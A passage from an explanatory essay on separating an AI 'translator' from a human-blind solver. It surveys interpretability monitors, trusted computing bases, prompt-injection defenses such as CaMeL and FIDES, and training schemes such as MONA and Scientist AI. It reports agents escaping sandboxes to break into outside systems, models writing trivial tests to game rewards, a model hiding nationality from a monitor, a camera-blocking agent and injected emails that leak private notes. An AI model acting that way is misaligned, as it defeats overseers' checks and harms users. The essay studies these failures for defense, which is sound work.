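Developers could also look inside the translator for signs that it had information about the evening gap. They already read the reasoning that language models write before an answer, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

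Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside neural networks. In December 2026 it said it had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text have proved practical enough that Anthropic bases monitors of its deployed models on them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

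Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one such tool, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how activity in a middle layer of a network affects the words the model may produce later, and uses this estimate to list the concepts that the layer represents. The original version averages over many positions in text, some of which contribute mostly noise. A newer version sorts the activity into clusters, fits a separate estimate to each and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. It also filters out words that seem spurious. In the team's tests, the newer version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

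If "evening" and "no service" appeared in such a readout while the translator was writing that every stop keeps two buses an hour, developers would have a reason to check the timetable. The readout would not prove that the translator meant to mislead, because an honest translator might consider the evening service and leave it out to save space. Garrabrant had this difficulty in mind when he doubted that an overseer could tell honest work from manipulation. But the council needs to know about the missing buses in either case, so a monitor can be useful without determining intent.

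The readout translates a network's activity into words, so it can fail in the same ways as a translation of the council's request. It may leave out something important or use a familiar word for a concept that doesn't quite match. The filter adds another risk, because a word that looks like noise to developers could occasionally be the one that reveals the problem.

Developers can check the tool's readouts on models whose internal steps they already know. For example, they might train a test translator to hide one fact and see whether the tool reveals it. They can also change the activity that the tool labels "evening" and see whether the translator's answers about evening buses change. These tests give better evidence than a plausible readout, but they cover only the facts that developers thought to plant or alter. A tool that passes them might still miss a concept that people have no word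 for.

The Jacobian lens has one advantage over the translator it examines because it applies a single fixed calculation at each layer and so can't adjust its output to a reader's reactions. A tool that used a language model to describe the activity in a fluent paragraph would be easier to read, but would bring back the problem the programmers had with AI-written comments. If developers also trained it on how convincing they found its paragraphs, they would create the same incentive as they would by training a translator on approval.

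## What does the idea of a small trusted core in computer security teach?

Developers can't yet examine a translator well enough to be sure it is honest, so they might try to rely on less of it. Computer security engineers have worked this way for about fifty years. They assume that most of a large system may be faulty or hostile, and design it so that only a small part has to work correctly.

### What "trusted" means

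A system's *trusted computing base* consists of the parts whose failure can break the system's security, even if every other part works correctly. "Trusted" here means that the system relies on a part, whether or not it is trustworthy. A badly written program that stores everyone's passwords is trusted in this sense. Putting all the human modeling into a translator means relying on the translator in the same way, and doesn't make it more trustworthy.

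The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, used the term in its standards for grading computers that would hold classified information. It adopted three requirements from an earlier report for the mechanism that decides who may read or change what. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, it must check every request, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

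A small trusted core helps partly because fewer parts can break security. Suppose a system relies on 100 parts, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With only three parts, the chance is about 3%. People can also examine a small part in full, which lowers its chance of a serious flaw below 1%.

The Orange Book limited a system to the lower evaluation classes if its trusted part had grown to cover most of the system, because evaluators could judge such a system mainly by testing it, and no test of something so complex is exhaustive.

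### The print queue that needed an exemption

Early designers tried to put everything critical to security into a *security kernel*, a core that applied one policy to all other software. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, explained why this did not work in practice. On a military computer, a program with access to highly classified information could not alter less classified files, because it might leak secrets through them. The program that ran the print queue had to read files of every classification, so it ran at the highest level, and the rule stopped it from deleting less classified files after printing them.

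Designers solved this by exempting the print program from the rule. But every exempted program became part of the trusted computing base, and Rushby wrote that "we do not know what it is that we have to prove" about such programs, because no theory covered what they had to satisfy.

The translator is in much the same position as the print program. In a design with a human-blind solver, the rule is that information about people should not reach the solver. The translator needs an exemption, because the solver can't design a useful bus network without some of that information. Nobody has fully worked out what conditions a translator must meet to deserve the exemption.

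Rushby suggested that designers picture a system as separate machines joined by a few wires and give each machine requirements that suit its job, instead of imposing one policy on everything. A *separation kernel* reproduces this arrangement on a single computer by keeping programs apart and passing messages only along permitted channels. It does not enforce the wider policy, so it can be very simple. An early example for the PDP-11/34 minicomputer used about 5,000 words of memory, including its data.

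To verify such a kernel, Rushby proposed cutting the permitted channels on paper and proving that the programs are then completely isolated. If they are, the kernel has no hidden channels. For the bus system, a proof like this could show that while the translator and the solver run, nothing passes between them except through the interface that developers log. It would not show what the solver had already learned about people during training.

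### Two cores that people can check

The seL4 kernel is a modern example. As Klein et al. (2014) explain, nothing protects a computer from faults in its kernel, so any bug there can do arbitrary damage. Designers therefore keep the kernel small. When seL4's developers first verified it in 2009, it had about 8,700 lines of C code, while the Linux kernel now has tens of millions of lines. They proved that the code does what its specification requires, and later that it can keep programs isolated from one another. The isolation proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and a few other parts work correctly, and it does not cover some indirect ways of leaking information.

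In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple cites HACMS, a US military research program, as evidence that engineers can build isolation that software cannot break. In one HACMS trial, attackers who already controlled one program on an unmanned helicopter could not reach its flight controls. Dalrymple wants developers to verify the computing environment this way before they train any model large enough to pose a serious accident risk. He expects this to take a lot of engineering.

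Isolation fails easily when designers overlook a channel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a recent incident in which OpenAI ran AI agents in separate sandboxes with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The agents exchanged messages and reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The package service was part of the trusted computing base whether or not anyone had listed it. A cache that both the translator and the solver could write to would create the same weakness.

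*Proof checkers* can be even smaller than seL4, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. The core of HOL Light, a proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines of code.

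This lets developers use a prover they don't trust at all, as with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude. Dalrymple would let a superintelligent system search for proofs in the same way, provided engineers had verified the checker. He argues that this does not require an endless series of checkers, because people can verify a checker by hand in a system such as Lean.

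### Why a translator can't be that small

The corresponding plan for AI would be to isolate all human modeling in one component, then make that component small and examine it thoroughly. Developers can try to isolate the modeling, but they have no known way to make the component small. A proof checker needs only a few rules, whereas a translator has to model what people mean by "cutting off" a district, what they use buses for and what they would leave unsaid. So far, only large learned models can do this with ordinary language. Reading the parameters of a seven-billion-parameter model at one per second would take about 220 years and would explain very little about how the model works.

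The translator's output is also hard to check. No simple calculation can confirm a reading of "strand" the way multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,051. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a plain-language policy and its formal translation must agree on what is allowed in every situation the system could reach. But plain language is ambiguous, so nobody can check this directly, and any automated judge would be right only with some probability.

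The specification belongs to the trusted core too, because a valid proof about the wrong statement is useless, as the *AuXSpec* team found. The world model belongs there as well, since Dalrymple and colleagues define the verifier's guarantee relative to both. The council therefore relies on at least five things:

| Part of the trusted core | Typical size | How people can examine it |
|---|---|---|
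| Isolation kernel | Thousands of lines | Proof, under stated assumptions |
| Proof checker | Hundreds or thousands of lines | Reading and proof |
| Specification | A single formula up to a long document | Reading and example cases |
| World model | Depends on how much of the world it covers | Comparison with data |
| Translator | Billions of learned numbers | Tests and partial readouts of its activity |

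The translator alone would put this system in the Orange Book's lower classes. Suppose the kernel and the checker each have a 0.1% chance of a serious failure and the translator has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them fails is about 10.2%, and a perfect kernel and checker would lower it only to 10%. This supports the view that the translator only moves the risks. However, the calculation leaves out the solver, because the checker rejects any plan that it can't prove meets the specification. Removing the most powerful component from the trusted core is a gain, though a smaller one when the specification omits something important.

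### Reducing what the translator may do

Developers can reduce the translator's authority even though they can't make it small. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, which means giving each component only the permissions its job requires. The bus translator could read the council's request and the list of quantities in the world model, but not the members' emails or voting records. It could write requirements only in a fixed format, and it could not adopt a plan or order buses.

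One of Rushby's examples shows how a small program can limit a large one. An encryption device sits between a computer and a network. The component on the computer's side handles unencrypted messages, and its software is too complex to verify. Most of its output is encrypted, but addressing information has to bypass the encryption unit, and the component could smuggle out secrets through the bypass. Rushby therefore placed a simple program, the *censor*, on the bypass to check that the traffic looks like legitimate addressing information. The censor can't stop all smuggling, but it can reduce it to an acceptable level.

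A censor between the translator and the solver could enforce a useful rule, which is that the translator may add requirements to those that people have written but may never remove or loosen one. Write *H* for the set of networks that meet the handwritten requirements and *T* for the set that meets the translator's. The solver must then choose from:

*H* ∩ *T* ⊆ *H*

The solver can choose only networks that meet the handwritten requirements, whatever the translator writes. If the planners have written "at least two buses in every hour" correctly, the translator can't bring back the timetable that ends at six. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out the same advantage in security policies, where narrowing the set of permitted actions keeps every earlier prohibition in force.

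The translator could still misuse its power to add requirements. Suppose 1,000 networks meet the handwritten rules, and 50 of them contain a shuttle that never leaves its district. The translator could add requirements that only three networks meet, all with the shuttle, and the censor would pass those requirements because their format is correct. To expose this, developers could run the solver with and without the translator's additions, then show the council how the two networks differ. People would also have to set the objective themselves, since changing it can change which network the solver chooses without loosening any requirement.

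### Language models with divided privileges

Engineers already limit the authority of language models to defend them against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads. For example, an email might tell an AI assistant to ignore its user and forward private messages to the attacker. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models. One model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any untrusted data, while the other reads that data but can't change the program or use tools (Girrens and Wang, *SPA*, 2026). CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool use.

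*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system built at Microsoft. Suppose a user asks it to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model calls a tool that fetches the emails, but FIDES stores their text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner then has an isolated model summarize the variable's contents. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable, and the planner tells the messaging tool to send that variable's contents. The planner never reads the emails, so instructions hidden in them can't change which tools it uses.

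The planner may open a variable if it needs to see its contents. FIDES then marks the planner's later decisions as influenced by untrusted data and blocks any action for which the policy requires trusted input. The planner can avoid most of this risk by asking the isolated model for only a yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room to insert instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tasks and planted attacks. With the language model GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner with no policy checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with the checks on. Without attacks, the systems completed these percentages of the tasks:

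| Type of task | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four types, task completion fell from about 84% for the ordinary planner without checks to 50% for FIDES. Using a better model recovered some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. But many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the kind of behavior the policy is meant to prevent.

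Later systems face the same trade-off. In Girrens and Wang's SPA, the planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs. With this separation alone, only four of 949 attacks succeeded in testing. Adding checks on how information flows through the plan stopped those four, but reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. The checks do address a real danger, because a fixed plan to pay an invoice will send the money to an attacker if the attacker wrote the account number on the invoice.

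Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons miss a benefit of formal policies. Ordinary agents often need a person to approve each important action, while an agent with a formal policy needs approval only for actions that may violate it. Their agent, which takes the policy into account when it plans, completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions, but a mistake in that approval affects all ten.

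A council that approves a specification makes the same kind of decision, since everything the solver does afterward depends on it. The programmers Kaufman and Murali studied missed many incorrect assertions, so one approval may be a weak safeguard.

### What divided privileges leave unprotected

A system can control a model's actions without controlling what it writes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent that reads a user's private notes and an attacker's email, has an isolated model draft a reply, and sends it. Instructions in the email can make the isolated model quote the notes in the reply. This requires no unplanned action, because the plan always included sending a reply. Tracking the source of each value can catch the leak, since the reply depends on private notes.

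A summary that misleads without leaking anything is much harder to catch. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the isolated model write an empty summary. Their count of successful attacks excludes those that only altered text without changing the agent's actions or revealing secrets. Their policies also treat answers to the user as inconsequential and apply only to tool calls. This is reasonable for protecting a mailbox, but the bus translator's most dangerous output is its answer to the user.

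Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, considers the leading systems hard to trust fully, because designers can easily make mistakes where information enters or leaves the tracked part, and exceptions to the rules are hard to audit. For a small programming language that can describe AI agents, Garby proves a stronger guarantee called *noninterference*, which roughly means that changing the untrusted data cannot change the trusted results. Developers could use it to keep a stranger's email from affecting the bus specification, but not to block the translator's own influence on the solver, because the translator's job is to influence what the solver looks for.

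### When the translator helps to write the policy

The analogy breaks down over where the policy comes from. The Orange Book's first requirement is an explicit, well-defined security policy. The military already had rules about who could read classified documents, and engineers had to make computers follow them. On a phone, an app's developer chooses a fixed set of permissions before anyone installs the app. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an AI agent has no such developer. Its user describes a task in ordinary words, and the task may change along the way. Existing methods for turning those words into a formal policy usually rely on a language model whose output nobody validates.

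CaMeL and FIDES avoid part of this problem by trusting the model that interprets the request. Kolluri and colleagues state the shared assumption that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, while the data may be hostile. But the planning model does the translator's job of turning a person's words into formal steps. These systems protect it from outsiders and do little to protect the user from it. They could block instructions that a bus company hid in a document the translator consults, but they would still carry out the translator's own misreading of "two buses an hour".

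*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted, whether it misbehaves because of an attacker, a mistake or its own goals. But the paper's protections apply to actions, and it leaves aside sycophancy and deception within models. It also counts the policy as part of the trusted computing base and accepts that enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what people intended. Girrens and Wang likewise warn that a wrong policy can block safe work or allow unsafe work.

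Security policies also normally let the authorized user make the final decision. Suppose the planners have written a rule that every resident must be able to reach the hospital by bus. The censor will block the translator from removing the rule, but the council can remove it. If the translator's report persuades the council that the rule is too expensive, and the council deletes it, the censor has no grounds to block the deletion. The solver may then return the network with the shuttle and a valid proof, even though no component has exceeded its authority.

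## Can a translator understand people without gaining from steering them?

Limits on a translator's access and format can't stop it from talking the council into deleting the hospital rule. Several designs instead let the translator keep its model of people but train it so that it gets no reward for steering them.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An *oracle* is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents two oracle designs based on the pessimistic assumption that some answer would persuade people to release the system from its confinement, and that the system can find that answer.

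Their *counterfactual oracle* earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. Usually the software shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the software hides the answer for good, waits for the true value and scores the answer against it. Write *F* for the true value, *o* for the answer, and *I* for a number that is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people see it. One suitable reward is:

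reward = −*I* × (*F* − *o*)²

A persuasive answer can't raise this reward, because the answer has no readers whenever it counts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast therefore earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. A system scored on published forecasts would have scored better by announcing 10.5, because publishing that forecast would have raised the profit to 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

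The counterfactual oracle has no reason to do that, but its forecast of 6 is wrong once investors read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that people consult oracles because they want the answers to influence them. On this view, the danger is that several forecasts might each come true once published, so an oracle that picks one is deciding the company's future. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report the smallest range that stays correct however readers act on it, even if they act on only part of it. If investors respond to a range as they would to some single forecast within it, the company's range is 6 to 10.5. The oracle then doesn't have to choose between forecasts, but investors learn less from a wide range.

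Neither version suits a translator's explanations. A profit forecast is right or wrong even if nobody reads it, but an explanation succeeds only if someone reads and understands it. If the software hides the report on the bus network, there is no understanding to score. Counterfactual planning, as described in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), avoids hiding real answers because the answer goes unread only in the model that the system plans with. But if nobody reads the explanation in that model, there is still no understanding to score.

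The counterfactual design fits the translator's other job better. Suppose the city hides the translator's specification on one request in twenty, has its planners write their own, and rewards the translator for how closely the two match. The translator then gains by predicting what the planners would write and can't gain by persuading them. But the planners must do a twentieth of the work by hand, and the translator will learn to reproduce their omissions, much like the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe. If planners usually forget to ask whether a route reaches the hospital, a perfectly trained translator will leave out that question too.

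### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, may only pick from a list of answers that people have checked in advance. Suppose the planners prepare eight readings of "two buses an hour", such as two in every hour, two on average over the day, or two in every hour until evening. Picking one conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A 300-word report conveys more than a thousand bits, at roughly one bit per letter.

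With three bits, the worst a translator can do is pick the worst reading on the list. If the planners remove every reading that permits a timetable ending at six, the translator can't choose one. But the list must also include what the council meant, so somebody has to think of the hospital before the translator can choose a reading that mentions it.

A series of harmless choices can add up to something harmful. Ten choices from lists of eight options allow about a billion combinations, too many for people to check. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the system to receive its full reward for each answer before it gets the next question. In their example, two oracles each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer. If nobody can score the first half until the second arrives, both oracles may gain by together producing a dangerous message.

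People do read this oracle's answers, so an answer can also become correct by influencing them. For example, a council told that it meant a daily average may simply agree. The city could combine the two designs by hiding some of the translator's picks from planners and having them choose from the same list.

Lists help much less with the report. In the earlier example, the translator chose five of twenty true facts about the plan. That choice conveys only about 14 bits, but it still allowed the translator to leave out the shuttle. To protect against omissions, a city would have to decide in advance which facts every report contains, and the translator would have little left to explain.

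### Leaving changed minds out of the score

Instead of restricting answers, developers can exclude some of their effects from the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if designers can't easily say what it should be like and a system could do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs are one example. A *path-specific objective* ignores any reward that a system gains by changing the delicate part. Write *U* for the ordinary reward and *Z* for the delicate part:

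score of an action = E[*U* after the action, but with *Z* as it would be after a default action]

Everitt and colleagues used nearly the same comparison to detect a control incentive. Here it becomes the training objective.

In a simple test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, so it responds to changes in the delicate part, here the person's position, without having a reason to cause them.

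This could protect the hospital rule. Suppose that, given its present wishes, the council would rate the network with the shuttle 4 out of 10 and a better network 7. The translator could write a report that persuades the council that hospital trips don't matter, after which the council would rate the shuttle network 9. A translator rewarded for the final rating would do best to write that report. If developers instead score every network by the council's original wishes, the shuttle network gets 4 whatever the report contains, and the translator does better with the other network.

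Developers would have to treat the council's wishes as delicate but not all its beliefs. If the objective ignored every change in what the council believes, all reports would score the same and training would not favor informative ones. But wishes and beliefs are hard to separate. Learning that the rule would double the cost of the fleet could give the council a good reason to drop it, yet a translator trained this way would gain nothing by mentioning the cost.

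The method also requires predicting what would have happened after the default action. Experiments can't generally reveal this for effects that unfold over several steps, so developers need a causal model or a simulation with further assumptions.

Even with a good model, removing the incentive to influence people doesn't stop the influence. The team tested a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The approach makes people safe only if their preferences are *stable*, meaning that unintended influence rarely does harm. A council that reads every plan in one translator's version may gradually adopt the translator's priorities, even if the translator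 gains nothing from this.

### Approval before the outcome

Some manipulation takes several steps. A translator could write a lax specification, let the solver find a network that looks impressive, and then earn high marks for its report. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward the lax specification, because an early step gets credit for the rewards it makes possible later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that credit. Each step earns only its own immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be:

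ordinary training, from step *t*: *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

MONA, at step *t*: *r*ₜ + approvalₜ

The overseer may think far ahead but must not wait to see how things turn out. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this in three settings. The first closely resembles a translator working with a solver. A language model received a programming task in ordinary words, wrote tests that a correct program should pass, and then wrote the program. One score measured whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole task. Another counted how many of those tests the program passed.

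Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the team had kept back. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote much better programs, although both methods used the same scores. A translator that shares in the solver's success has the same incentive to write a specification that is easy to satisfy.

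The second setting tested whether a model could get around a monitor. A language model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. The team had made nationality useful for predicting the right decision, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. After ordinary training, the decisions depended on nationality even though the summaries never triggered the monitor. The decisions did not depend on nationality after MONA training.

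In the third, an agent pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera. It was supposed to push in one box, but it could block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined results the original team released for a neural network in this setting. After ordinary training, the network cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

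Those MONA results relied on approval from a perfect overseer. Heath replaced it with models that had learned to predict good and bad behavior from examples. The best of these runs still showed no cheating, but the agent completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath used far less training than the original team, so the low figure may be due more to the short runs than to learned approval.

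Approval must also stay independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden use of nationality returned. They therefore argue against the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues used to make shopping chatbots more honest. Hindsight feedback penalizes a single misleading answer once its effects appear, but it also rewards any longer scheme that makes the results look good. MONA removes the reward for such schemes but does nothing about single misleading answers.

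This gap matters a great deal for a translator because writing a report can be a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't cure sycophancy and that the system still has an incentive to make its overseer think well of each step. The misleading report, with an approval score of 0.85, would still score higher than the honest one, at 0.70. MONA would mainly be useful earlier in the process, where planners would judge each specification before the solver runs and its score would exclude the council's later reaction.

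The method also makes a system less capable. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. An overseer who judged moves in advance would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, but they don't recommend MONA for 2025 systems.

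### A predictor with no stake in the answer

MONA and path-specific objectives still train a system to pursue rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a Scientist AI that is meant to have no goals but to learn as much about people as about anything else. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the project, compares it in *Introducing LawZero* to a psychologist, who "can study a sociopath without acting like one".

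Its core is a *Predictor*, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposed training method. Software would first rewrite the training text so that claims and facts look different. If a planning office wrote that an outlying district "keeps a regular service", the data would record who wrote this, when and in which document. Only statements such as direct measurements and proved theorems would appear as plain facts. The Predictor would have to work out how likely each claim is to be true as part of explaining why somebody made it.

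People could then ask whether "residents of this district can reach the hospital by bus", which is a question about the bus network, or whether "the council would say that residents can reach the hospital by bus", which is a question about the council. The direct translator and the human simulator differ in the same way, and the data format is meant to keep the two distinct.

The second requirement is *consequence invariance*. Training must reward the Predictor only for how well it fits a fixed dataset, never for what happens after people read its answers. Developers also must not choose between two versions by comparing their effects in use. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game to be right. A Predictor trained on fixed data gains nothing from making its own predictions come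 true. It can still forecast the effects of its answers if asked, because forecasting an effect doesn't require preferring it.

A Predictor could do part of a translator's work. Given the council's request and a prepared list of eight readings, it might assign 90% to "two buses in every hour" and 4% to "two on average over the day". To provide explanations, the design includes an *Explainer*, which proposes statements relevant to a question. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is and uses them to reach its answer, much as a proof sketch can make a theorem more believable. Training favors statements that improve the prediction, whether or not they please the reader, so the explanations may be honest but hard to follow. If developers then tuned the Explainer on readers' ratings, they would bring back the incentive to win approval.

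A third part, the *Guardrail*, uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the software withholds the answer. The same check could screen an ordinary translator's report by estimating whether releasing it would make the council more likely to approve a plan it would reject if it knew the full timetable. Knowledge of the council would then help protect it. But people would have to define the harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question and do not resolve.

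### How strong is the case for Scientist AI?

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even behind its Guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Before training, a Predictor's settings are random. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors found among random ones that fit the data about equally well, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share by. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

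The argument depends on whether both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical messages each, and the Guardrail wrongly passes all 10,000 messages. If each error had an independent 1% chance, all 10,000 would occur with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in a neural network often share a cause. If a flaw with a 1% chance of occurring made the Predictor overlook gradual harm in general, the chance of all 10,000 errors would also be 1%.

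They expect *C* to be small because, under consequence invariance, training does not select for dangerous Predictors. This is the more convincing half of the argument, and it applies directly to manipulation. A system that is never rewarded for readers' reactions lacks the main pressure that made the approval-trained models in earlier experiments more misleading.

But the bound doesn't cover a translator's most likely failure. It concerns harms that need many errors or very large ones, and it excludes honest mistakes, while leaving the shuttle out of one report takes only a single omission. The summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) describes a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That property is valuable to people who know what to ask, but it would be less useful to a council that doesn't think to ask about evening buses.

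The data format may also work least well on what people mean or want, which is where a translator most needs it. Nearly everything written on that subject is somebody's claim, whereas mathematics and measurement supply plenty of plain facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor's grasp of factual statements will carry over to such subjects, and they say that this needs testing. They also limit their accuracy guarantee to statements that are definitely true or false, which may exclude the statement that a district with no evening buses has been "cut off". They concede that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network could contain beliefs that it can't express in words.

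Another objection concerns the software people build around the Predictor. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that the case for a goal-free system covers it only without additional software, which can easily give it goals. The case therefore depends on people keeping a commitment not to add such software. A translator needs software that holds conversations, remembers requests and queries a solver, so the case would not cover it from the start. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that economic pressure to reduce human oversight will keep pushing developers toward autonomous agents, even if less agentic systems could be just as capable.

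Bengio launched LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero released the formal safety case in July 2026. Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the case rests on assumptions, proposes experiments to test them, and describes extensions to agents as current research. The paper specifies what the software that separates claims from facts must do, but gives no finished method for doing it. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. A city might therefore be able to use LawZero's technology to check a conventional translator well before it could use that technology to replace one.

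### Specialists who write the specification themselves

The simplest way to keep a translator from gaining by manipulation is to have people do its job. Specialists would interview residents, write the specification, run the solver and explain the result to the council. This is one of the two options Kumar and Garrabrant allowed, and it keeps human models out of the software except for data such as hourly boardings.

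*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) studies an oracle that answers only mathematical questions, the kind of tool such specialists might use. According to the paper, a larger AI system could exploit flaws in such a tool to manipulate its user, so even a tool with a narrow subject needs a reliable checker.

Human specialists can flatter a council too, and a consultant who wants another contract has a reason to. But specialists are far easier to hold responsible, because a council can question them in public, hire a rival to review their work, or sue them. A consultant's habits also affect only their own clients, whereas a flaw in a popular translator would reach every city that uses it at once.

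Relying on specialists to write specifications mainly takes time and scarce skill. Few people have both the formal logic and the local knowledge that the job requires, and every change to the request goes back to the same small group. Most people would never get such help with everyday requests, so a solver that only specialists could use would be much less useful than one with a translator. Specialists also make the mistakes that earlier experiments found in expert reviewers, and they can't write a specification for a problem they don't understand.

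Cities could share the cost of specialists by having them prepare material that many people reuse. A team could write and test eight readings of "two buses an hour" once, and a low-bandwidth translator could choose among them for hundreds of cities. New kinds of request would still go to the specialists. This is somewhat less flexible, but the specialists would spend their time on the material where a mistake would affect the most cities.

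It would be hard to keep the specialists' work fully human. A planner with a long queue of requests will be tempted to have a language model draft the specification and then to approve the draft after a quick reading. Kaufman and Murali's results suggest that such a reading would miss many errors. A city that pays for human specialists but doesn't give them enough time may end up with an AI translator that nobody is monitoring as one.

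## Which dangers does the separation reduce, and by how much?

Few cities could afford to have specialists write every specification, so most would choose between one AI system that does everything and a translator paired with a human-blind solver. The pair is the better choice if it is less dangerous than the single system, even if it isn't safe in every respect.

### A comparison danger by danger

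Suppose the integrated system is a single model that talks to the council, designs the bus network and explains it. The first six dangers in the table are the ones in *Thoughts on Human Models*. The last two, mistranslation and misplaced trust, come mainly from splitting the work and relying on proofs.

| Danger | Integrated system | Separated pair | Change | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker audits | Can choose both the plan and the report for how they look | Only the translator can do this, through the report | Falls for plans, moves for reports | The solver never learns from the council's verdicts |
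| Wrongly encoded values | A mistake can turn a detailed model of people's wishes against them | A mistake in the solver can use only what the specification contains | Falls | The specification is far from a full account of what people want |
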